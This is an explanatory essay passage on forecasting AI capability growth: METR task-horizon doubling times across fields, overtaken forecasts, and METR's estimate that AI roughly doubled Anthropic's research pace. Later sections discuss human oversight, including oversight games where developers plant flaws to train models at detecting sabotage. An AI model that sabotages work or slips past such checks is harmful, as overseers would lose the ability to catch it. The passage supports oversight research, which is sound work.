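AI was much worse at operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Its horizons on these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. The formula gives a similar delay of 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months. Part of the gap may have had little to do with intelligence. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks.

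In self-driving, by contrast, Tesla's system took about 20 months to double the distance or time it could drive between failures. At that rate, a 40-fold improvement would take almost nine years. METR found no field in which progress had stopped or was clearly slower than exponential, but people can keep an advantage for a decade even when progress is steadily exponential.

METR pointed out that its sample probably favoured fields where AI progresses quickly. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark when AI is about to make progress on it, and developers can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills mostly missing from the benchmarks. Because so few of the fields had short horizons, METR couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. It also didn't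 know whether AI performance on real work lags benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves more slowly.

The method doesn't suit every kind of work either. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant relationship with the price of the job. If jobs that are harder for people aren't harder for AI, there is no meaningful horizon to put in the formula.

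Even within software, the estimated rate depends on the period and the tasks. With its early-2026 suite, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A 40-fold gap would take 34 months to close at the slowest of these rates and 16 months at the fastest. Much of the difference seems to be a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, driven by models that reason before answering.

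The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, argued in early 2026 that growth would probably slow that year or the next, because companies couldn't keep rapidly increasing the computation they used for reinforcement learning once it made up a large share of their budgets. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet, since its 95% interval excludes the earlier seven-month doubling time.

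One reader of the post noticed that the 80% horizon returned to its earlier, slower growth after o3, while the 50% horizon kept accelerating. Noise may have inflated the latest 50% figures. But if the difference is real, people could keep jobs that demand reliability for longer than the usual trend implies.

A deeper problem with comparing rates across fields is that no measure of AI ability has equal units, which *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains by contrast with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase, but a doubling of the horizon in mathematics may be a much larger or smaller improvement than a doubling in driving. METR's comparison can show how soon AI might handle longer tasks in each field, but not that AI is becoming more capable at the same speed in both.

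### Forecasts that AI overtook

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour software horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

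The revision may have gone too far. In November, leading models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours), which is at the top of Cotra's January range but well short of 100 hours. The January forecast was also less wrong about dates than about hours. If horizons had reached 24 hours in December 2026 and then doubled every seven months, they would have reached 40 hours in June 2027, about half a year later than they did. That is a modest forecasting error, but losing half a year would matter a lot to a company that had planned to use the time to replace its human reviewers.

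Cotra also doubts that task length will be much of a barrier beyond a few weeks. Several people can usefully share a month-long project, though not an hour spent fixing one bug. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, one agent might divide a much larger project among many others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. Where it works, AI would take over very long projects sooner than the doubling formula implies.

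When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The 5% score was therefore not a sign of a lasting human advantage on these problems.

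These examples are a biased sample, because a task that AI suddenly masters attracts more attention than one that stays difficult. Self-driving cars, for instance, took far longer to develop than many people had expected.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far assume a constant doubling time, but AI could shorten it by helping researchers improve the next models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

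Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates, which use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

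*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or three times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

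Faster work by each researcher doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for a training run. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had tried to estimate the effect on researchers from the amount of code they produced. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that each researcher's output had more than doubled, but others at METR disagreed.

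Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. The public may also learn about an acceleration late. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in mid-July. An overseer who relies on published estimates could therefore overestimate how much time remains.

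The effect of a twofold acceleration in AI progress would depend heavily on which fields it reached. In a field where the doubling time is 12 months, AI needs five years and four months to close a 40-fold gap. If progress in that field doubled in speed after the first year, the wait would fall to about three years and two months. If only software progress accelerated, the wait would stay the same, and people would spend those five years overseeing systems whose capabilities were growing even faster. METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time for software while AI was already helping researchers, so halving it would probably count some of the acceleration twice.

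### What the fast trends leave out

People who expect human advantages to last can reply that almost all of this evidence, including the Anthropic estimate, which covers only well-specified work, comes from verifiable tasks. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far such progress carries over to work where success is harder to measure. That question can't be answered from the barriers already broken in mathematics.

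The reply protects less of human oversight than it might seem to. Each of the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied has a winner. A developer that plants a flaw in a program knows the right answer, so it can reward a model for finding the flaw and repeat the exercise thousands of times. AI may therefore get better at detecting known kinds of sabotage about as fast as it gets better at coding. The developer can't produce an answer key this way for judging whether a new kind of behaviour is dangerous or whether a training run should stop.

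Nobody has measured a doubling time for those decisions. If judgment improves two to three times more slowly than AI overall, as Greenblatt suspected, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to 7 to 11 months, and AI would need roughly three to five years to close a 40-fold gap. But the 40-fold figure comes from other kinds of work, and METR's grades for evaluation design are verbal, so they can't be used to calculate a better one.

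Measuring the rate would take more than two tests. Suppose a developer finds that AI's horizon on safety reviews has grown from 10 minutes to 20 in six months, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the true growth could be anywhere from about 1.1-fold to 3.5-fold. The doubling time would be between about 3 months and almost 3 years, and AI would need between 18 months and 15 years to improve 40-fold.

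More frequent tests would narrow the range and give earlier warning. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's horizon grows tenfold in a year, so it could go from 48 minutes to eight hours between annual tests. With a test every three months, it would less than double between tests. The developer would also have to keep adding harder cases, as METR did when its software suite could no longer tell the best models apart.
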